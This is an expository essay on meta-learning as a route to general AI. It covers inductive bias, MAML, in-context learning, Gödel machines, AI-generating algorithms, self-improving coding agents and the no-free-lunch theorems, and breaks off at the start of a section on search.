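# Meta-learning as a route to general AI, and whether any learner can do without prior knowledge

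## What are meta-learning and inductive bias?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many separate learning problems so that it learns to solve new ones faster. An ordinary image classifier might learn only to tell cats from dogs. A meta-learner trains on many problems of this kind, such as telling cats from dogs and cows from sheep, and researchers then test how well it tells horses from zebras after seeing a few labelled pictures. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis.

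Some researchers see meta-learning as a route to general AI because a system that learns how to learn, with little built-in knowledge of any particular subject, might eventually handle any subject. The no-free-lunch theorems count against this hope, since they show that no learner beats chance on average over all possible problems. A learner that succeeds must favour some patterns over others, and much of the dispute is about where that preference comes from.

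### Tasks and unseen cases

A task is one learning problem. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, define it by four things: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p(x,y)$ that fixes which input–output pairs turn up and how often, and a loss function $\ell$ that scores how far a prediction falls from the truth. With cats and dogs, the inputs are pictures, the outputs are the two labels, and the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The learner receives a finite sample of pairs, the training data, and returns a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, its hypothesis. What matters is the expected loss of $f$ on a fresh pair:

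$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Generalisation means low loss on new pairs. A program that only stored its training pictures would make no errors on them but be useless on any others.

Training data alone cannot determine the outputs for unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. Take functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 into the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19, and suppose we observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, that fit these observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0, though most people would answer 0. For example, $f_1(x)=x$ sends 0 to 0, while $f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ sends it to 9. Further observations reduce the number of candidates, but the remaining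 functions still divide equally among the possible outputs for each unobserved input.

The size of a function family does not by itself favor $f_1$ over $f_2$. This setting has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and in learning theory, fitting three points with so large a family is risky. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 functions, the cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$, which contains $f_2$ but not $f_1$. Anyone who finds this family contrived is relying on a preference for straight lines that did not come from the three observations.

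### Inductive bias in three learners

That taste is an inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote it in a 1995 article on how to select biases. The term is not a criticism here, because a learner without a bias could not generalize beyond its data.

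Linear regression has an obvious bias. It predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, $y=w\cdot x$, so it cannot produce a curve whatever the data look like. It has a second bias when there are fewer examples than weights. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the usual least-squares method picks the shortest one.

A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across a picture and combines their responses layer by layer. Its designers built in locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes as the idea that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) also lists two-dimensional neighbourhood structure and translation equivariance, which means that if a cat shifts in the picture, the network's internal responses shift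 with it. The network therefore does not have to learn about cats separately in each corner.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, has much less of this built-in bias. Its attention layers let every element of the input draw on every other, near or far. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into patches and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer. At the start of training, its position markers carried no information about where each patch sat in the image. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million images for pre-training, the best version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same collection. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", which seems fair for image-specific bias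 but doesn't imply that the transformer has no bias.

Transformers have an inductive bias. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random starting weights are biased towards functions of low sensitivity, roughly those whose output seldom changes when a single input bit flips. The theory also predicts that transformers should effectively fail to learn even "return the first bit", but in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths, so the proof overstates the difficulty at those lengths. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports a stronger bias towards simple functions in transformers than in plain multilayer networks, which makes transformers less prone to fit noise.

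The most direct evidence of which tasks suit these biases comes from *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They replaced the main non-linear functions inside a small transformer with adjustable curves, tuned the curves to one task, froze them, and retrained the rest from scratch. On four-digit addition, the tuned design learned two to three times faster than the standard one. Most of the gain vanished on other algorithmic tasks, where many tuned designs did worse than an ordinary transformer. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small but carried over between datasets much better. So the standard transformer's biases fit language fairly well but arithmetic badly.

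### Priors

A prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities, one for each hypothesis, assigned before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the wrap-around example, this just means ruling out every function that contradicts an observation.

If the prior is uniform over all functions, each of the nineteen answers for input 0 still has probability 1/19 after the three observations, so the learner has only memorised three points. Now suppose that half of the prior is spread evenly over the 361 straight lines and half over the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. One line fits the data, with weight $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{361}$. Nineteen polynomials fit, with total weight $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{19}{130{,}321}$. The odds are 19 to 1 for the line,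 and the learner gives the answer 0 a probability of about 95%. If the contrived cubics replace the lines, the same arithmetic gives 95% to the answer 9. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, and the answers differ because the priors do.

Engineers rarely write down a prior for a neural network, but Teney and colleagues treat an architecture's bias as one, meaning a weighting that favours some of the many functions that fit the data.

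### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-learning tries to obtain such a bias by training. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a collection of animal pictures with only ten images per species, too few to train an ordinary classifier properly. But the skills needed to tell cats from horses, such as finding the animal, tracing its outline, and comparing ears and noses, are much the same as those needed to tell cats from dogs. A system could learn those skills from many pairs of species and then need only a few pictures to tell a new pair apart.

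Training therefore runs on two levels. The inner loop learns a single task from its few examples. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns, according to how well the inner loop did. If $\phi$ stands for whatever the outer loop may adjust and $A_\phi$ for the resulting learning procedure, which turns a training set $S$ into a hypothesis, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y)\sim T}\,\big[\ell_T\big(A_\phi(S)(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

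To evaluate this expression, we train on $S$, predict the output for a new input $x$ from the same task, and measure the loss, then average over samples and over tasks drawn from $p(T)$. Because we measure the loss on new data, a procedure that only memorises $S$ scores badly. Researchers also hold back whole tasks for the final test, much as they hold back examples in ordinary learning.

The task distribution $p(T)$ describes which tasks the meta-learner meets and how often it meets each. A person usually chooses this distribution, and the choice matters because the objective is an average over it. Training can therefore improve results on common tasks even if it worsens them on rare ones, and tasks outside the distribution do not count.

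### A written procedure with a learned part: MAML

Meta-learners differ in how much of $A_\phi$ people write down. Woerner and colleagues call a system algorithm-explicit when its designers specify the learning procedure and training fills in only part of it. Their example is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Its inner procedure is ordinary gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. MAML learns the weights from which the descent starts.

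The simplest demonstration uses sine waves. Each task is one wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the learner has to predict the wave's height at inputs between −5 and 5. The model is a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Training starts from random weights $\theta$ and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of waves from the task distribution.
2. For each wave $i$, sample ten points and take one gradient step on them from the shared start: $\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$, with $\alpha=0.01$.
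3. Sample new points from the same wave and compute the loss of the adapted weights, $L_i(\theta_i')$.
4. Move the shared start so as to reduce the sum of those losses: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and step 4 completes the outer loop. Step 4 differentiates through the gradient step in step 2, which introduces second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues dropped them on an image benchmark, one-shot accuracy barely changed, falling from 48.70% to 48.07%.

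At test time the network received five points from a new sine wave. Its mean squared error was 0.67 after one gradient step and 0.35 after ten. A network trained on all the waves pooled together had errors of 2.41 and 2.19 after the same numbers of steps. This is a weak baseline. Finn and colleagues explain that different waves assign different heights to the same input, so pooled training teaches the network little more than their average. A more telling result is that the MAML network still traced the whole wave when all the points lay in one half of the input range. Points in one half don't determine the shape of the other, and nothing in a plain two-layer network favours periodic functions, so the bias came from the task distribution, in which every function was a sine wave. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020) describes this sampling of waves as a prior over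 amplitude and phase.

### A procedure inside the network: in-context learning

In an algorithm-implicit system, a network $g_\theta$ takes the examples $S$ and the new input $x$ together and returns an answer, $\hat y=g_\theta(S,x)$. Nobody writes the inner procedure. Any learning procedure is in the trained weights, and an observer can identify it only from how the answers vary with the examples.

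The best-known case is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights. A language model given the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English translations, followed by *chien*, continues with "dog". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term for the inner loop of meta-learning, with training on a large body of text as the outer loop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the network's hidden states change during the inner loop, so the prompt works as temporary training data. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 really learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training.

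Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made that question easier to study by training a transformer only on random linear functions of 20 inputs. For each prompt they drew 20 weights from a normal distribution, used them to generate input–output pairs, and trained the network to predict each output from the pairs before it. On new functions, its normalised error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to least squares, the best possible method here. Recall cannot explain these results, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

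The regression-like procedure that the network carries out may be gradient descent, at least in simple cases. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can transform its inputs exactly as a step of gradient descent on a linear model would. When they trained such a layer on regression tasks, it learned essentially that solution. In this narrow setting, training produced the same procedure that MAML's designers wrote by hand. The team expects the result to explain only part of what full transformers do, and *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) notes that trained in-context learners can resemble several different statistical estimators, depending on the model and the data.

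Woerner and colleagues see a trade-off between the designs. A written procedure brings strong assumptions, which help when training tasks are scarce and hurt when new tasks differ greatly from them. An implicit procedure avoids those assumptions but needs far more training tasks. They describe implicit learners, including their own system TAIL, as having minimal inductive bias. That is true of the bias designers put in by hand, but a trained implicit learner can be as heavily biased as any other.

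### What "domain-agnostic" can mean

A domain-agnostic learner has a design that uses no knowledge of a particular subject, type of data or environment. The label can apply to the architecture alone. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* describes a transformer that takes each pixel as a separate input and has position markers that start out random, so nothing in its design reflects the layout of an image, although it still trains on images. Similarly, Brown and colleagues use one general architecture for every task in GPT-3, but train it on human-written text, which is full of knowledge about the world.

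The label can also apply to the training tasks alone, as it would for a convolutional network trained only on randomly generated problems, or to both the architecture and the tasks. Garg and colleagues' transformer comes close to the latter, since its architecture was not designed for regression and its training data were random numbers that did not represent anything. But every function used in training came from a family that the researchers had picked, and the transformer learned to extend its examples to fit that family.

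## Why try to learn the learning algorithm instead of designing it?

Finn and colleagues wrote MAML's inner loop by hand, and Garg and colleagues picked the family of functions that their transformer learned to fit. Researchers who see meta-learning as a route to general AI want a machine to make these choices too. They argue that people make such choices badly, and that evolution produced human intelligence without anyone making them.

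### Schmidhuber's programme and the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber has pursued this aim since his 1987 diploma thesis. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes one of the thesis's methods as genetic programming applied to itself. Genetic programming imitates evolution by varying programs at random and keeping those that score best. A second level used the same method to evolve better genetic programming, a third level worked on the second, and so on. Computing cost about a hundred million times more in 1987 than it does now.

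Schmidhuber separates true meta-learning from transfer learning. In transfer learning, an ordinary network trained on one collection of images learns another faster because it has a better starting point, but its learning procedure stays the same. He also excludes methods that only adjust a few settings, such as a mutation rate. He requires the learning algorithm to be a program in a universal language, one that can express any computation. The program's instructions must be able to rewrite any part of it, including the part that does the rewriting, and a surrounding framework keeps only the useful rewrites. By this standard MAML looks closer to transfer, since it learns only a starting point.

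Learning the learning algorithm is attractive because the designer's ideas no longer limit what the system can become. Schmidhuber expects a good meta-learner to discover for itself how to plan, draw analogies and set subgoals, wherever these help. But a universal language only determines which learning algorithms the system can express. The system also needs an inductive bias to determine which rewrites it tries first and which it keeps.

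Deciding which rewrites to keep is also hard. From 1994 Schmidhuber worked on learners that run only once, without resets. In such a learner, an early rewrite affects all later ones, so a reward may result as much from an old change as from the latest one. His Gödel machine of 2003 was meant to solve this problem by proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it as a solver that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility, the average reward it can expect.

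Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal. While its current program runs, a second part searches for proofs. If this proof searcher proves that making a particular change to the code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Because the comparison includes the option of waiting, the machine shouldn't accept a small gain that prevents a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls this form of self-improvement mathematically optimal.

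A Gödel machine's guarantee that a rewrite is beneficial depends on its axioms. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities for what the environment will do, and the machine takes these from the designer's initial description of the world. That description therefore includes a prior, and a machine with a bad prior could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change will improve a system, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about that system. For example, giving a coding assistant a tool for running tests looks like an obvious improvement, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse the assistant in another, and the effect depends on how its language model was trained.

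### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), reached a similar position from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation.

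Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical models that did more computing beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and hand-designed features, but later replaced these methods with neural networks.

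Sutton's explanation is largely economic. Computation becomes exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as though their supply were fixed. That is nearly true over a single project, so built-in knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, the extra computation matters much more, and a program designed around human knowledge may not be able to use it well. Sutton adds that the world is too complex for anyone to write simple, accurate accounts of space, objects or other agents. He would build in only the methods for discovering such things.

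This history is good evidence against programming in experts' detailed theories of a subject, but much weaker evidence against inductive bias in general, because the winning methods had plenty of it. The chess and Go programs had the exact rules of their games, which let them examine as many positions as the hardware allowed. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The later image transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues dropped most of this built-in structure but needed far more data. In these cases, broad assumptions replaced narrow ones as data and computation grew.

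Search and learning also need something to optimise. A chess program can count wins, but nobody has a comparable score for general intelligence.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune turned this line of thought into a research plan in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). He proposes an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that would automatically learn as many of the components of intelligence as possible. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components one by one and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. He lists more than fifty candidate components, from convolution to theory of mind, and calls the list very partial. Combining them all by hand might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

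The plan has three parts, which Clune calls pillars. The first is to learn the architecture. By 2019, automatic search had already produced a record-setting network for ImageNet, a benchmark that human designers had worked on intensively. The second is to learn the learning algorithm, through methods such as MAML, networks that learn through their internal activity, and learned rules for reinforcement learning. The third is to generate the environments for this learning. Clune considers this pillar the least understood and probably the hardest.

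The third pillar matters because ordinary meta-learning relies on people to choose the task distribution. Self-play partly solves this problem, since a Go program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. But the game never changes, and Clune points out that no amount of Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. An algorithm also can't simply favour environments that make learners more intelligent. Even if IQ tests measured intelligence perfectly, all bacteria would score zero, so the tests couldn't be used to choose between them.

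Clune and his colleagues had just built a small example, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which generates obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot:

1. A neural network learns to steer the robot over an easy course.
2. Once it does well, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. POET tries the existing networks on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard or too easy for them.
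4. A copy of the best network moves to the new course and trains there, while training on the older courses continues.

When a network got stuck on one course, a network that had trained on another often outperformed it. Still, the courses differed only in their hills, gaps and tree stumps, because those were the features the researchers had chosen to vary.

A more flexible generator could produce almost any environment, so it would need a way to select the ones worth keeping. Clune says he doesn't have an answer. His most promising suggestion is to reward environments that experienced learners master faster than beginners do, provided the experienced learners still have something to learn. The first condition favours new tasks that share structure with old ones, so it is an inductive bias about tasks. Clune also considers restricting the generator to simulated physics like our own, which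 would make useful environments easier to find. He accepts that AI-GAs are "not free of building blocks".

Clune expects a compute-intensive outer loop to produce learners that, like people, have powerful priors and can solve new problems from a few examples. He doesn't claim that a learner can succeed without priors, but he hopes to avoid having people choose them. In 2019 he thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty.

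### The argument from evolution

Clune argues that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution produced human minds from simple replicators, without foresight or understanding. In meta-learning terms, evolution was the outer loop, and an animal's learning during its life was the inner loop.

Evolution shows that general intelligence, at least of the human kind, can arise without a designer who understands it. But the process may not have been domain-agnostic, because evolution ran in a single physical world and the brains it produced only had to cope with that world's regularities. Animals are born with some of this adaptation to that world, although the genome limits how much they can inherit.

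The argument also leaves open how much computation such a process needs. The best-known estimate comes from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, whose derivation Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes. Cotra assumes that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any given time, and that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. That gives a combined $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations per second. The process lasted roughly a billion years, which Cotra rounds to $10^{16}$ seconds:

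$$10^{25}\ \text{operations per second}\times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}=10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* compares this figure with another of Cotra's benchmarks, the computation one human brain performs while it matures. She estimates that a person's brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, which comes to about $10^{24}$ over thirty years. OpenAI used roughly a third of that to train GPT-3. On these numbers, the outer loop used about $10^{17}$ times as much computation as one person's inner loop, and it is hard to see how anyone could pay for that much.

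The computation required could be greater still. Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation in nervous systems, whereas anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Sempere's post suggests that a long run of fairly simple games might be enough, in which case simulating the environment would add little. But that is hard to reconcile with Clune's point about Go. If simple, fixed games can't lead to general intelligence, the generator will need rich environments, which take a lot of computation to simulate.

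Cotra's figure is also subject to a selection effect, which *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* examines. Observers exist only where evolution has produced them, so we would find a success in our own past even if such successes were extraordinarily rare. The figure estimates the computation used in one successful run. If most runs of that length fail, the expected computation needed for a success is much greater.

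But engineers don't have to copy evolution's inefficiency. Cotra treats $10^{41}$ as an upper bound, and Clune predicts that researchers will work out what environments contributed to evolution and save many orders of magnitude of computation by reproducing only those contributions. He had no estimate of how many, and he acknowledged that an AI-GA might need far more computation than anyone then had. Evolution is therefore good evidence that the programme is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to think that researchers will have enough computation to carry it out.

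### Language models propose the changes

The best-known recent successors to the programme reduce the computation needed by starting with a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, of which Clune is a senior author, tests each rewrite by experiment instead of requiring a proof. It begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent looks through records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own source code to add it. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Weaker agents can still be picked, since a change that looks poor now may prove useful later.

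After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes gave the agent better editing tools. Others changed how it worked, for example by having it make several attempts and having a language model choose the best.

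The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because the system had used those scores to select agents. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the original's 20%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, against 19% for the original.

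The language model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The instructions for each improvement came from a hand-written procedure designed for coding agents. A coding agent that gets better at its job also gets better at rewriting itself, but this doesn't hold for most other work. Learning to write better poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own source code.

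Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tackled this limitation with a single editable program that combines a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They ran the system on two jobs at once. One was to read an AI research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write a reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping and therefore a different reward function.

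Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives the median score of the best agents on problems reserved for the final test.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
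| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Complete Hyperagents system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have done better. In a fairer comparison, with the hand-adapted system, the complete system scored somewhat higher on both jobs, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the system could adapt itself to two new jobs about as well as researchers could adapt its predecessor by hand, which is a modest instance of Clune's trend from hand-designed to learned solutions.

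Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improved meta agents could improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the original meta agent, the median score was still zero after 50 rounds of search. Meta agents from the earlier runs produced large gains, and a further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from them rather than from the task agents transferred with them. These meta agents had learned general techniques such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. Some of the gain may come only from using the right format, though, because the starting agent again failed by using the wrong one, and the transferred meta agents came from runs that had already overcome that problem.

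Other successors change different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the productivity of whole lineages of agents to guide its search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* applies the approach to learned optimisers, programs that learn how to adjust candidate solutions.

Investors have also become interested. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes the start-up's prediction that AI which recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms will be the fastest path to superintelligence. Pratty reports in the technology publication Sifted that Clune is on the start-up's team. The published evidence doesn't yet support such a strong prediction. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings,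 get better at producing them, but none that demonstrates unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. *Hyperagents* draws the same conclusion about its own results.

### Is the search still domain-agnostic?

The design of the loop is fairly domain-agnostic. The agents are Python programs, Python can express any computation, and nothing about an archive or a parent-selection rule is specific to coding or robots. The proposed edits, however, depend on prior knowledge, because a language model chooses which ones to try, and it learned what sensible edits look like from human writing and code. It supplies a prior over programs that strongly favours the sort a human engineer might suggest. For instance, the paper-reviewing agents improved by adopting checklists and explicit decision rules.

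We can't tell from the experiments how much of the success depends on this prior. In both projects the complete system did better than versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, so the loop adds something to what the language model knows. But neither comparison replaced the language model's edits with random ones, the kind of variation that genetic programming used in 1987. Zhang and colleagues say the underlying model's capabilities limit the Darwin Gödel Machine.

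Clune's 2019 paper already suggested giving the environment generator access to the Internet, and he has since made pre-training on human data a fourth pillar of AI-GAs. In a later lecture, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he says that meta-learning from scratch could in theory learn to explore difficult environments but "might take forever". He argues that AI-GAs are possible without a planet-sized computer if they build on "giant human datasets".

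Human data also gives Clune a way to choose environments. Hand-written measures of novelty tend to go wrong because an agent can satisfy them without doing anything interesting. An agent rewarded for new movements, for example, may twitch forever. Clune's group instead uses a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting, reasoning that its training data includes a great deal of what people have said on the subject. This is practical, but it puts human judgement back into the task distribution, which the third pillar was supposed to generate automatically.

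Sutton might object that a language model contains a great deal of what we have discovered, when he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Clune could reply that human data is a shortcut past an outer loop that would take too much compute to run, and that the system may still go beyond its starting point. This is reasonable, but it means the success of these systems is not evidence that an outer loop could find the necessary priors without human help.

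## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical versions of an old problem in philosophy. David Hume argued in 1739–40 that however often two things have occurred together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about cases beyond our experience, a passage that the website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes as a forerunner of the theorems. Logic can't justify the inference, because a pattern can stop without any contradiction. Past success can't justify it either, since relying on past success is an inference of the same kind. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added another difficulty. Call an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined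 after that date. So even someone who trusts past patterns has to choose which pattern to extend.

### The counting proof

The simplest no-free-lunch theorem can be proved just by counting. Ebtekar and colleagues state it for functions from $n$ possible inputs to $k$ possible outputs. Suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs.

1. Each of the other $n-m$ inputs could have any of the $k$ outputs, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations.
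2. Choose one unseen input and one output for it. That leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions give this output.
3. The share is $k^{n-m-1}/k^{n-m}=1/k$, whichever output we chose.

The learner sees the same data whichever of these functions is the true one, so its answer can't depend on which one it is. However the learner uses the data, its answer is right for exactly one in $k$ of the functions that fit the data.

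In the earlier example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, the line $f_1$ and the cubic $f_2$ both fit the three observations, but at input 0 the line gives 0 and the cubic gives 9. About 15 quintillion of the fitting functions agree with the line there, and as many agree with the cubic. A learner that predicts 0 is right for the first group and wrong for the remaining 273 quintillion functions. The cubic is like "grue", since it matches every observation so far and then departs from the obvious pattern. A learner that generally prefers low-degree polynomials would pick the line here, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this preference fails badly on other functions that seem simple, such as the one that sends 0–9 to 0 and 10–18 to 10.

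Testing hypotheses on new data doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the learner picks a fitting function at random and tests it on two more inputs. The function has one chance in 361 of passing. If the learner keeps drawing functions until one passes, that function matches five observations, but its outputs at the other 14 inputs are still random.

### Wolpert's theorem for prediction

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result. It compares learning algorithms by their off-training-set error, which is their error on inputs that did not appear in the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many target functions for which A has the lower expected error as there are for which B does. In a later restatement, Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*,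 puts one version of the theorem this way: the sum

$$\sum_f P(C_{\text{OTS}}\mid f,m)$$

is the same for every learning algorithm. Here $f$ runs over all target functions, $m$ is the number of training examples and $C_{\text{OTS}}$ is the off-training-set error. With two possible labels, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The averages are equal because the full distributions of results are equal. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The table shows the number of wrong predictions made by three of these rules, all of which predict T on the first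 day.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the remaining one. The other 125 rules, including some that nobody would call learning, have the same distribution of mistakes.

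Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst, and the theorem implies that it is just as good on average.

A pack of eight cards, four red and four black, shows how this can happen. Suppose we turn over three red cards and one black. One method predicts the more common colour so far, and another predicts the less common one. If we test them by leaving out each of the four cards in turn, the first method is right three times and the second only once. Cross-validation therefore chooses the first method and predicts red for the remaining cards, but three of those four are black. Anti-cross-validation chooses the second method, predicts black and gets three right.

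### The exact conditions

Wolpert's theorem averages uniformly over all target functions, so a function with no pattern counts as much as a straight line. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's formal statement of the theorem allows any distribution of inputs, as long as every way of labelling them has equal weight.

The theorem also excludes inputs the learner has already seen. If they counted, a learner that remembered its examples would beat one that forgot them. In practice this condition often makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider 40 yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the expected error on all inputs differs from the expected error on unseen inputs by less than about one in a million, because a new input almost never repeats an old one.

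The theorem also depends on the loss function. It holds for the usual count of right and wrong answers, but not for every other measure. Suppose the outputs are the numbers 0 to 18 and the loss is the squared distance from the truth. Averaged over all functions, always guessing 9 gives a loss of 30 and always guessing 0 gives 111, so a learner that knows nothing about the function still does better by guessing the middle.

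Finally, the training labels must depend only on the function's values at the training inputs. Otherwise, the labels could carry information about its values at unseen inputs.

### The theorem for search

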